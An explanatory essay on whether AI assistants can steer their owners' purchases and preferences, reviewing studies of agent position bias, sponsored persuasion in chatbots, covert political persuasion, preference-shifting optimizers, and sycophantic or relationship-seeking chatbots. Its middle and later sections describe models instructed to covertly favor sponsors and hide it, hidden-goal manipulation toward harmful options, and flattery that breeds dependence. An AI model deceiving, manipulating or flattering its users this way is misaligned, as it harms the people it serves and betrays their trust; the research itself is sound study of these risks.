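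A default's influence probably depends a great deal on whether the owner already wants the product. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, but not on whether they are told about the nudge. A vendor would therefore gain little by proposing headphones to someone who has no use for them, and much more by choosing the pair for someone about to buy some. In the search experiment, a $1 payment raised Bing's share among Google users to 31% for two weeks. This implies that many of them were close to indifferent between the two search engines, and in Shirali's model such users are the most likely to give in. The disclosure finding also suggests that a "default choice" label would change few decisions, though it doesn't show whether owners notice an undisclosed promotion.

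An action that goes ahead unless the owner objects has the same structure as automatic enrollment. Inertia, implied advice and the sense that the matter is settled all favor the assistant's choice, so we should expect the largest effects here. But pension savers kept their money and could ignore the account for years, while a coffee drinker who gets the wrong coffee finds out at breakfast and can complain. Repeated purchases give owners more chances to learn than a pension does, at least when the fault is easy to see. A price that is slightly too high is much harder to notice than the wrong coffee. The owner also has to see the message in time to object, which is less likely if the assistant sends twenty notifications a day. Subscriptions that renew until the customer cancels raise the same difficulty, and regulators have long experience with those.

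The organ donation figures are the least useful for predicting what owners will do. Becoming a donor is a one-time decision with no price, and the donor never experiences the result. The rates of nearly 100% in opt-out countries are not a reason to expect owners to accept nearly everything an assistant proposes.

### How the assistant picks its first proposal

In the older studies, an employer, a government or a browser company chose the default. When an assistant shops, an AI model chooses what to propose, and the layout of a shop's page can influence the model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured this influence in an imitation shop. The shop displayed eight products in two rows of four, and the agent had to put one in the cart for a "typical person". The researchers shuffled the positions at random, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and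 added badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". They did this 500 times for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines.

All three of the main models tested favored the top row, but they favored different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favored the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If Claude Sonnet 4 had a 4.5% chance of choosing a product in the bottom right corner, it was about five times as likely to choose that product in the middle of the top row. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price, while for Gemini it offset a rise of only 17%.

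The researchers estimated these effects with a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying choices. Each product gets a score, U, which depends on its position, badges, price, rating and reviews, along with a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent picks product j is then

e^U(j) / (e^U(1) + e^U(2) + … + e^U(8)).

A badge adds a fixed amount to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being chosen. For Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" adds 1.06, so the odds are multiplied by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9. The badge raises these to 2.9 to 9, a chance of about 24%. The next table repeats this calculation for the other models and changes, always starting from a 10% chance.

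| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |

The agents gave less weight to advertising when the shop labeled it, which is good for owners. But they favored products the shop itself endorsed, which may be the ones that earn it the most. An advertiser can still benefit from a "Sponsored" placement in the top row, because the gain from the position can exceed the loss from the label.

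Telling the agents to ignore position hardly changed their position bias. The bias also persisted when they received the products as a plain text list, so it doesn't come from how they view a screen. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, but some position bias remained. An assistant that has a record of its owner being careful with money might therefore resist a shop's endorsements better than these agents, which had no information about the buyer.

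The agents also made plain mistakes. In one test where the products were identical except that one had a slightly higher rating, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated product about 29% of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Sellers could also exploit the agents' biases. When another AI model rewrote one product's description without inventing any features, that product's share of purchases rose by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by almost 24 points.

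These models are from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer errors, but an update won't necessarily remove the biases. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. The imitation shop also had no product pages and only eight items to compare, so a real assistant would have more information to use. It might also encounter other traps, such as the pre-ticked boxes that Tang and colleagues' agents left ticked. An assistant that does this can leave its owner with the website's default choice.

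None of these biases requires a disloyal vendor. An assistant may propose the product in the top row because of a quirk in its model, even if its vendor earns nothing from the sale. But a vendor that received a commission would have little reason to correct a quirk that favored its partners.

### What a small tilt could cost

All figures in this example are invented. An owner makes 200 purchases a year through an assistant, at $30 each. In half of them, the assistant first proposes a product that earns the vendor more and costs 5% more than an equally good alternative. The owner keeps that proposal 80% of the time.

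200 purchases × 1/2 × 80% = 80 purchases

80 purchases × $30 × 5% = $120 a year

The owner loses $1.50 at a time, which adds up to $120 a year, or 2% of the $6,000 they would otherwise have spent. A million such owners would lose $120 million a year.

The owner keeps 80% of the proposals, but the default doesn't explain all of those choices. Suppose the owner, shown both products side by side, would have picked the more expensive one in 20 of the 100 cases anyway, perhaps for its color. The default then changed only 60 purchases and cost the owner $90. The result also depends on the markup. At 20% instead of 5%, the same 80 purchases would cost an extra $480, but the owner would be more likely to notice and refuse.

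Checking would hardly be worth the owner's time. The owner doesn't know which half of the proposals is affected, so they would have to check all 200. At five minutes each, that is almost 17 hours of work to save $120, or about $7 an hour. An owner who thought it over might reasonably accept every proposal and still object to the tilt, because an assistant that proposed the cheaper product would have saved them the $120 without any checking.

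## Do people notice when an assistant steers them for someone else?

In that example, the assistant favored a product only by proposing it first. An assistant can also argue for one product and against the others, and a seller might pay for that. Assistant vendors already sell advertisers a place in or near the conversation, on terms that vary by assistant.

### Advertising in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By late October it was offering them in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that ads were earning at a rate of $2 billion a year before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The higher rate reflects a seasonal spike and may not last.

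Adults on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription, may see ads labeled as sponsored below answers. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers can't alter its answers. If personalization is on, the ad system can use past chats and memories as well as the current conversation. Advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks. At launch, OpenAI planned to show the most relevant ad first (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The help page now lists advertisers' bids as a factor too.

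OpenAI offers dots on its more expensive plans, which have no ads, so dot owners don't currently see any. Meta says that Muse has no ads either. Google appears to be preparing ads for Gemini. Horne (2026) reports in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that the company is hiring an engineering director to develop ads that draw on several messages in a chat. Google has already tested ads in AI Mode, a feature of its search engine.

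Microsoft's Copilot search ads appear beneath the answer with a "Sponsored" label, according to *Inside Microsoft’s Copilot search ads*, a marketing agency's article in the Star-Telegram. Windows Central reports that Microsoft's principles bar sponsored content from influencing the answer.

Amazon separates the two much less. Since August 2025, people who ask Alexa+ for product recommendations on an Echo Show, a speaker with a screen, have received "a mix of organic and sponsored options" (Amazon Ads, 2025). Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) also describes ads that put brand messages in Alexa's dialogue, some in audio. A newer format lets the owner buy without leaving the ad. In an example from Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026), someone responds to a Papa Johns ad, and Alexa, which remembers their favorite toppings,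 offers to order a large pepperoni. Amazon doesn't explain in either 2026 announcement how someone who only hears a reply would know that a company had paid for part of it.

Commission is harder to observe than advertising, because a vendor can collect it without showing the owner anything.

### Two products, then thousands of books

Most experiments on sponsored conversation test answers that themselves favor the sponsor, which OpenAI and Microsoft have promised not to give. The results therefore show what a vendor could gain by breaking such a promise, rather than what ChatGPT or Copilot does now.

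*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people discussed a hypothetical choice between two products with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4. The researchers instructed the assistant to steer people subtly toward one product without lying, and varied which one. They estimate that about 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favored the other product. About 39% didn't notice the steering. The assistant also influenced the choices of the 61% who did, though less strongly.

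Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, used a more realistic task. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book from a catalog of 5,495, and the participants expected to receive the one they chose. They randomly chose one book in five to be "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

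Afterward, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the group's average score.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
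| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot did not by itself significantly change how often people chose sponsored books. The large increase came when the researchers told the model to persuade. Only 22.3% of the people in that group reported any bias, although those who did could usually name a sponsored book. When the model also had to hide its intent, 14.6% reported bias. Hiding the intent lowered the rate of sponsored choices by about 20 percentage points, but it was still well above the rate with placement alone.

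In every group, however, more than 60% of participants swapped their book for $1 in cash. They probably didn't care much which book they picked, and people with weak preferences are easier to steer. The sponsored book may also have suited the reader about as well as the others, because each time the chatbot searched the catalog, it received the five books that best matched its query, one of which was sponsored.

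### What the models did when told to favor a sponsor

All five models followed the instruction, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between them in how well they persuaded people. Without the instruction, the models described sponsored and unsponsored books in much the same way. With it, they wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book and nearly always praised it in superlatives. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes far more often, but they rarely made outright false claims.

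The models were also 55 percentage points more likely to add caveats or warnings to an unsponsored book than to a sponsored one, and 42 points more likely to give it a flat, perfunctory description. These two tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise did. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this doesn't prove that the caveats changed people's minds. But it could help explain why so few people noticed the steering, since readers can discount a gushing description but can't easily tell when a lukewarm description of an unfamiliar book should have been warmer.

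When the model had to hide its intent, it wrote fuller descriptions of the unsponsored books and relied less on personal appeals. The caveats became less common but didn't disappear.

In the imitation shop described earlier, AI agents buying for a user were slightly less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" badge. That tendency doesn't protect an owner if the vendor instructs the model to promote the product.

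### When one option is clearly worse

Being steered toward a random book does little harm. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used choices with one good option and three harmful ones. Its 233 participants considered either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. The harmful purchases included products that were excessive or would make the buyer dependent, and the harmful responses to emotional problems included self-blame and disengagement.

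Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant, and rated them again. One assistant was neutral and tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of steering the person toward a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of goal plus a set of established psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28% | 61% | 60% |
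| Purchases: switched to the best option | 32% | 5% | 4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28% | 12% | 13% |

For the first row, the paper's abstract gives 36% with the neutral assistant and 62% with the hidden goal. The hidden goal raised harmful switches on purchases by between 26 and 33 percentage points, depending on which figures are used. Some people made harmful switches even with the neutral assistant.

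The psychological tactics didn't increase the number of harmful switches, but they did make people more suspicious. Among people who discussed purchases, 29% of those whose assistant used the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal and none of those with the neutral assistant. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about motives directly, so more people may have had doubts than mentioned them. Even so, 87% of those who discussed purchases with the assistant that had only the hidden goal found it helpful.

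The scenarios were hypothetical, and participants lost nothing by choosing badly, so the results may overstate the risk for people spending their own money. The researchers also screened out people whose health conditions could make them vulnerable to distress. Some of those people might be easier to steer, so the results could understate the risk to them.

### Why labels change so little

In the book experiment, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book without the warning and labels, and 55.5% did with them, a difference that could be chance. The labels may still have an effect, since the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The comparison is also somewhat weaker than one within a single experiment, because the labeled group took part in a separate study a few weeks later. Even with a 12-point fall, nearly half of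 participants would have chosen a sponsored book.

When a search result is labeled as sponsored, people know its position is for sale and can scroll past it. In a conversation, the chatbot also promotes the product through the wording of its advice. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't consider it when judging the chatbot's arguments. The label marked only the sponsored book, not the caveats about competing books, although those caveats were part of the promotion. Some of the models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

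Buying a labeled product isn't necessarily a mistake, since a sponsored book can be good. If the label had told people everything they needed to know, their choices would count as informed, however many sponsored books they picked. The researchers partly tested this by explaining at the end how the promotion had worked and letting everyone reconsider the $1 offer. In the labeled group, the share keeping their book fell by 5 percentage points, about as much as in the groups that had seen no labels. So the label apparently hadn't conveyed what some people later considered important. Most of those who had kept their book still kept it after the explanation, which suggests they would stand by the choice on reflection.

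Disclosure also depends on people resisting the steering they notice. Werner's participants didn't fully resist it, and in a study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who planned a trip with a scripted chatbot often followed advice whose tricks they had flagged. Participants with more trust in AI followed more of the slanted recommendations and reported less awareness of them. These correlations were modest, but people probably place a good deal of trust in an ambient assistant that has been useful for months.

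A more informative disclosure might be "This seller pays us, and two cheaper products also fit your request." None of these experiments tested a message like that. The warning could also come from a separate program rather than from the assistant.

### What would count against this conclusion

All this evidence comes from short encounters with an unfamiliar assistant, and people might behave differently with more at stake. Someone choosing a $900 laptop has reason to read reviews elsewhere, which the book study asked participants not to do. If labels sharply reduced sponsored choices when people bought expensive things with their own money, the pessimistic reading of the book study would apply mainly to small purchases. But high stakes don't always make people skeptical. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a national trial with 6,474 participants in which more than 60% followed a chatbot's high-stakes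 recommendations, though these concerned matters such as health and careers, not sponsored products.

Repeated purchases could also teach people to be careful but, as with the reordered coffee, only if they can tell that something is wrong. The book experiment assigned sponsorship at random, so the sponsored books were on average no worse than the others. A person could read them for years without finding a reason to complain.

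The strongest evidence against the conclusion would come from a months-long trial in which real owners spent their own money and researchers randomly switched promotion on and off. If the share of sponsored choices fell toward its level without promotion, and fell faster with labels, that would show owners can learn to protect themselves. Salvi and colleagues expect that people may detect more steering as they become familiar with it.

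Satisfaction surveys would not be enough to show whether people notice being steered. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that people seldom dismissed them. This is encouraging evidence about ads placed below an answer, but it would be much weaker evidence about promotion within an answer, because participants steered by Salvi's chatbots rated their experience more highly than those who used the search page.

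### The case for advertising

Advertising pays for assistants that many people couldn't otherwise afford. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads let more people use its tools with fewer limits or without paying. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it credits the ad-supported tier with helping to keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. Free users can decline ads if they accept fewer messages and lose some features, such as image generation. Someone who can't spare $8 a month may reasonably prefer the ads.

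Relevant offers can be useful. A person who asks how to cook for twelve may be glad to learn about a grocery delivery service, and a small company with a good product may have no other way to reach them. Microsoft Advertising reports that its relevance measures for ads are 25% better in Copilot than in traditional search, because a whole conversation contains more information than a few search terms. But a relevant ad can also be bad for the person who sees it, such as a casino ad shown to someone trying to stop gambling. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about mental health, which should prevent some of these cases.

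In the book experiment, when the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, people chose the sponsored ones about as often as they did on the search page. This suggests that an owner who accepts ads in a search engine has little reason to object to similar ads beside an assistant's answer. The owner has much more reason to object when the assistant's own words favor the advertiser.

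A vendor could come under pressure to cross that line. Earning $3 billion a year from ads works out to $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, while a Go subscription costs $96 a year. The figure is higher for users who see ads, since many don't, but there is still plenty of room to earn more from each of them. One way would be to have the assistant mention possible purchases more often, which would create more occasions for ads without letting any advertiser change an answer. OpenAI says that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

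Owners can't easily check such commitments. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* points out that users have no access to the training data or fine-tuning that would show whether a model favors a product. A vendor whose model does favor one risks a backlash if somebody exposes it. When Salvi and colleagues revealed the promotion, the share of people keeping their book fell by 3 to 5 percentage points in the chatbot groups but hardly changed among those who had used the search page. That risk gives vendors a reason to keep advertising out of their answers, as long as someone outside the company can find out when they don't.

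## Can long contact with an assistant change what its owner wants?

A reader who picks a sponsored book on a chatbot's advice has made one choice and may choose differently next time. An ambient assistant talks to its owner for months, so it might also change what the owner wants to read. The owner might then sincerely approve of the result, even on reflection.

### Choices, beliefs and preferences

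Suppose an owner buys a $300 pair of headphones on an assistant's advice. The assistant may have changed only a choice, if the owner took that pair because it was suggested first and would have taken a $100 pair suggested first instead. It may have changed a belief, if it convinced the owner that cheap headphones break within a year. Or it may have changed a preference, if a year of messages about sound quality made the owner start caring about audio equipment.

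One way to tell these effects apart is by what would undo them. If the assistant has changed only the owner's choices, the change disappears when the owner shops without it. If it has changed a belief, the owner still holds the belief when shopping alone, but drops it after seeing accurate figures on how long headphones last. A changed preference remains in both cases. The categories overlap in practice, since people who come to believe a hobby is worthwhile often start to enjoy it. A changed preference isn't necessarily harmful. Friends, teachers and books regularly change what people want, and people are often grateful.

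### How an optimizer can gain by changing its user

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model an AI system whose actions can affect how a person evaluates those actions. At each step t, the system takes an action a(t), and the person is in a "cognitive state" θ(t), which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions at that moment. The person's reward, R, depends on both. A system that tries to keep the person satisfied throughout will maximize

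R(a(1), θ(1)) + R(a(2), θ(2)) + R(a(3), θ(3)) + …

The system can raise this total by doing things the person already likes, or by changing θ so that the person becomes easier to satisfy.

A two-month example with invented numbers shows how the second way can win. At first, an owner rates a month of quiet evenings at 6 and a month of late-night chat at 4. A month of chat changes those ratings to 3 for quiet evenings and 9 for chat.

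| What the assistant does | First month | Second month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet in both months | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Quiet, then chat | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Chat, then quiet | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Chat in both months | 4 | 9 | 13 |

A system that looked only one month ahead would choose quiet, which scores 6 points to chat's 4, but one that looked two months ahead would choose chat, which scores 13 to quiet's 12. It would give up 2 points in the first month and gain 3 in every month after that. To make this choice, it would only have to learn that high ratings tend to follow a month of chat. It would need no concept of a preference, and nobody would have to program it to change the owner.

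The owner would score two months of chat at 8 and two quiet months at 12 by their original preferences. They would score the chat at 18 and the quiet at 6 by their new preferences, so they end up endorsing a plan they would have refused at the start.

In Carroll and colleagues' own, starker example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100, so the system's total reward is positive from the third step on. They also prove a more general result for simple cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back after switching. If the average reward after the switch is higher than the best the system could achieve without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always cause the switch, because the repeated gains eventually exceed the fixed initial loss.

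The numbers aren't enough to judge whether the influence was legitimate. If the assistant had encouraged morning runs instead of late-night chat, the table could be identical, and most people would call the result a good habit.

An earlier paper by Carroll and co-authors, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), tested the idea on simulated users of a system that chooses content for them. One version of the system maximized the users' rewards, and another was also penalized for shifting their preferences. The table shows how both scored under three sets of preferences.

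| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences they would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A vendor that measured only users' satisfaction at the time would conclude that the penalty had made its product 30% worse. But the system without the penalty was worth nothing when judged by the users' initial preferences. The researchers gave the simulated users preferences that content could change, so the results show what an optimizer does with such users, but not how changeable real people's preferences are.

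### Why there is no simple fix

Shortening how far ahead the system looks would remove the incentive in the two-month example, but it can cause other problems. For example, a system that ignores the future will choose clickbait, because clickbait raises engagement immediately and erodes trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored looking further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

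Another option is to judge everything by the preferences the owner had at the start. This would prevent the assistant from benefiting when the owner becomes easier to please, but it would also hold people to views they might have outgrown. A therapy chatbot that served a user's initial preferences could keep encouraging the unhealthy thoughts the user arrived with. Initial preferences can even favor a change that the person later regrets. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although living as one will make him miserable. An assistant that served that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he came to hate it.

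Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals allows an assistant to influence someone only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In the two-month example, late-night chat fails this test because it scores 8 under the original preferences, while doing nothing scores 12. But the morning runs would also fail, because their numbers are the same.

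These incentives arise only if the training signal covers a long enough period for preferences to change. Much of today's training scores single replies or short conversations. But training on retention, which Meta's researchers suggested after their experiment with heart emojis, would reward whatever brings people back weeks later. The theory is therefore a reason to worry about vendors that train on long-term use. It takes experiments to find out whether an assistant can really change people in this way.

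### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report the largest test of slow persuasion, which concerned opinions about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They built their own chatbot platform, recruited registered voters from three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and some of those people had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

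| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income | 54 per relevant conversation | 212 |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade", in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

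The 1-point change could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3.7. The more sensitive attitude scale detected a small effect. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that this effect grew over time.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, and it did so in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it.

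The argument's rarity doesn't fully explain its small effect. A passing mention may also be a weak way to persuade people. Among people who received the argument because of the group they were in, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few, but they were no more persuaded by it.

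The comparison also favors the open conversation because its participants answered the survey immediately afterward, while people in the covert group might have last heard the argument weeks earlier. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations offered an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening within a week. This suggests that the effect fades within days, but participants chose when these conversations happened, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

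A side experiment shows that some changes last longer. During the first month, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced account. The praise made attitudes toward social media more favorable by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that effect remained three weeks later. An assigned discussion apparently had more effect than weeks of passing remarks, though it concerned a different subject.

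These results could be different for ambient assistants, which can raise a topic without waiting for the user to do so. A vendor promoting products would also have more chances to persuade users than one promoting a political cause, because people ask about everyday purchases much more often than about basic income. In the trial, everyday money and work topics made up 4.5% of conversations, and abortion made up 0.04%.

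Pushing harder puts users off, however. Even this restrained chatbot made people slightly less willing to keep using the platform or recommend it to a friend, though their use did not detectably drop during the eight weeks. An owner whose assistant has months of memories and is connected to their accounts might be even slower to leave.

### One conversation, then action

Unlike most political opinions, personal advice calls for action. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o once, for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had also received suggestions from the chatbot.

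Participants followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. They followed advice 77.7% of the time when the chatbot had personal details about them, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. This increase is small, but the details came from questionnaires, and an ambient assistant would have far more personal information to use.

Discussing a problem did not improve well-being more than chatting about hobbies did. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterward than those who chatted about hobbies, but the two groups did not differ at the follow-up. Safety filters removed the few potentially harmful replies, so the result applies to mostly harmless advice.

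The trial shows that an assistant can influence what people do weeks later, at least by their own account, but not that it changed their preferences. Someone who takes up walking on a chatbot's advice may have already wanted to exercise but lacked a plan. Some participants may also have reported following the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they would. The high rate matters for ambient assistants mainly because owners will often ask for advice, and a vendor could slant it.

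### Wanting it more while liking it less

The clearest evidence that people's wants change is about their desire for the AI itself. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction wanting can increase while liking decreases.

The UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether this happens with chatbots. Their study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one extreme it was warm, joked and claimed to have feelings, and at the other it was cold and formal.

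People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the formal ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first session, but by only 4 points in the twentieth. Yet over the month, the relationship-seeking versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness rose over time. At the end, people who had used these versions also expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, again by about 6 points. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had just one conversation, and the chatbot's style had no detectable effect on this intention a month later, so repeated contact seems to matter.

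Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This figure could include people whose wanting and liking changed only slightly, because the researchers sorted everyone into four groups by whether each rose or fell. The difference between the chatbots is more informative. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a formal one, one more person will show this pattern.

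Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. This weakens a vendor's case for treating their growing attachment as evidence of value. If people had become healthier or less lonely, the attachment might reflect a sensible judgment about what was good for them. But the researchers asked about future intentions at the end of the month and didn't check whether people acted on them, so the change might have faded once the daily conversations stopped.

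Attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot, and the most effusive version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were somewhat below this peak, and that models had been moving toward it. A vendor that tuned its assistant for attachment would therefore make it much less effusive than the kind of companion that owners might recognize as a problem.

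### Five days of advice

Attitudes toward AI can also change within a week. In a Google DeepMind trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They felt closer to it with each session and became more willing to take its advice. Afterward, they found it more acceptable for people to seek friendship from chatbots or tell them intimate things.

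Those changes occurred whether or not the chatbot had information about the person. Some participants had a chatbot that drew on earlier sessions, some had one that drew on a long questionnaire, and the rest had one that kept no information. Neither kind of personalization increased closeness. Memory also made little difference in Kirk's four-week trial, although it led people to see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend. Repeated contact seems to have had more effect than memory, which is mildly reassuring about ambient assistants' memory but less so about their constant presence.

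After the five days, people in two of the three groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The third group, whose chatbot used the questionnaire, did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this chatbot's prepared knowledge may have seemed more machine-like, and so less of a substitute for a person. Everybody in the trial used a chatbot, so the results can't show how much attitudes would have shifted just from answering the same questions repeatedly.

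### Flattery and the wish to return

A sycophantic assistant could make itself harder to leave by telling owners what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which 800 people each had a single conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. Those whose chatbot took their side came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. But the comparison chatbot had instructions to treat the person's behavior as unjustified, so part of the gap may reflect people's dislike of being scolded.

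Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot for comparison and followed people for longer. Their main experiment had 1,364 American participants, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. Among users of the neutral version, this gap was 0.37 points wider on a seven-point scale. The difference between the two groups appeared early and persisted but did not keep growing.

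Users of the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. The researchers trace part of the lower satisfaction to these users feeling almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. If that is right, the assistant changed the standard by which they judged their friends, which is closer to a change in preferences than a bad purchase is. But the effect was small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory.

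When 500 other people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots for a few minutes each, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. They chose it largely because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to. Flattery is also hard to notice. In the trip-planning experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, participants flagged only 4% of sycophantic messages and followed 77% of the advice that came with them, the highest rate of any tactic tested.

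### What the trials could miss, and what they could exaggerate

In these trials, as in the shopping experiments, a single conversation could strongly influence what people chose or thought. The evidence for lasting change in what people want is much weaker. It consists mainly of small shifts in how people feel about AI and other people, which researchers measured on the last day of trials that lasted from five days to four weeks.

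Short trials can't show what happens over years. The one study here that spans a year, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. But the study didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so people who were already withdrawing from their friends may have been more likely to keep using one. Most of the original group also dropped out, and the researchers could correct for this only by making statistical assumptions.

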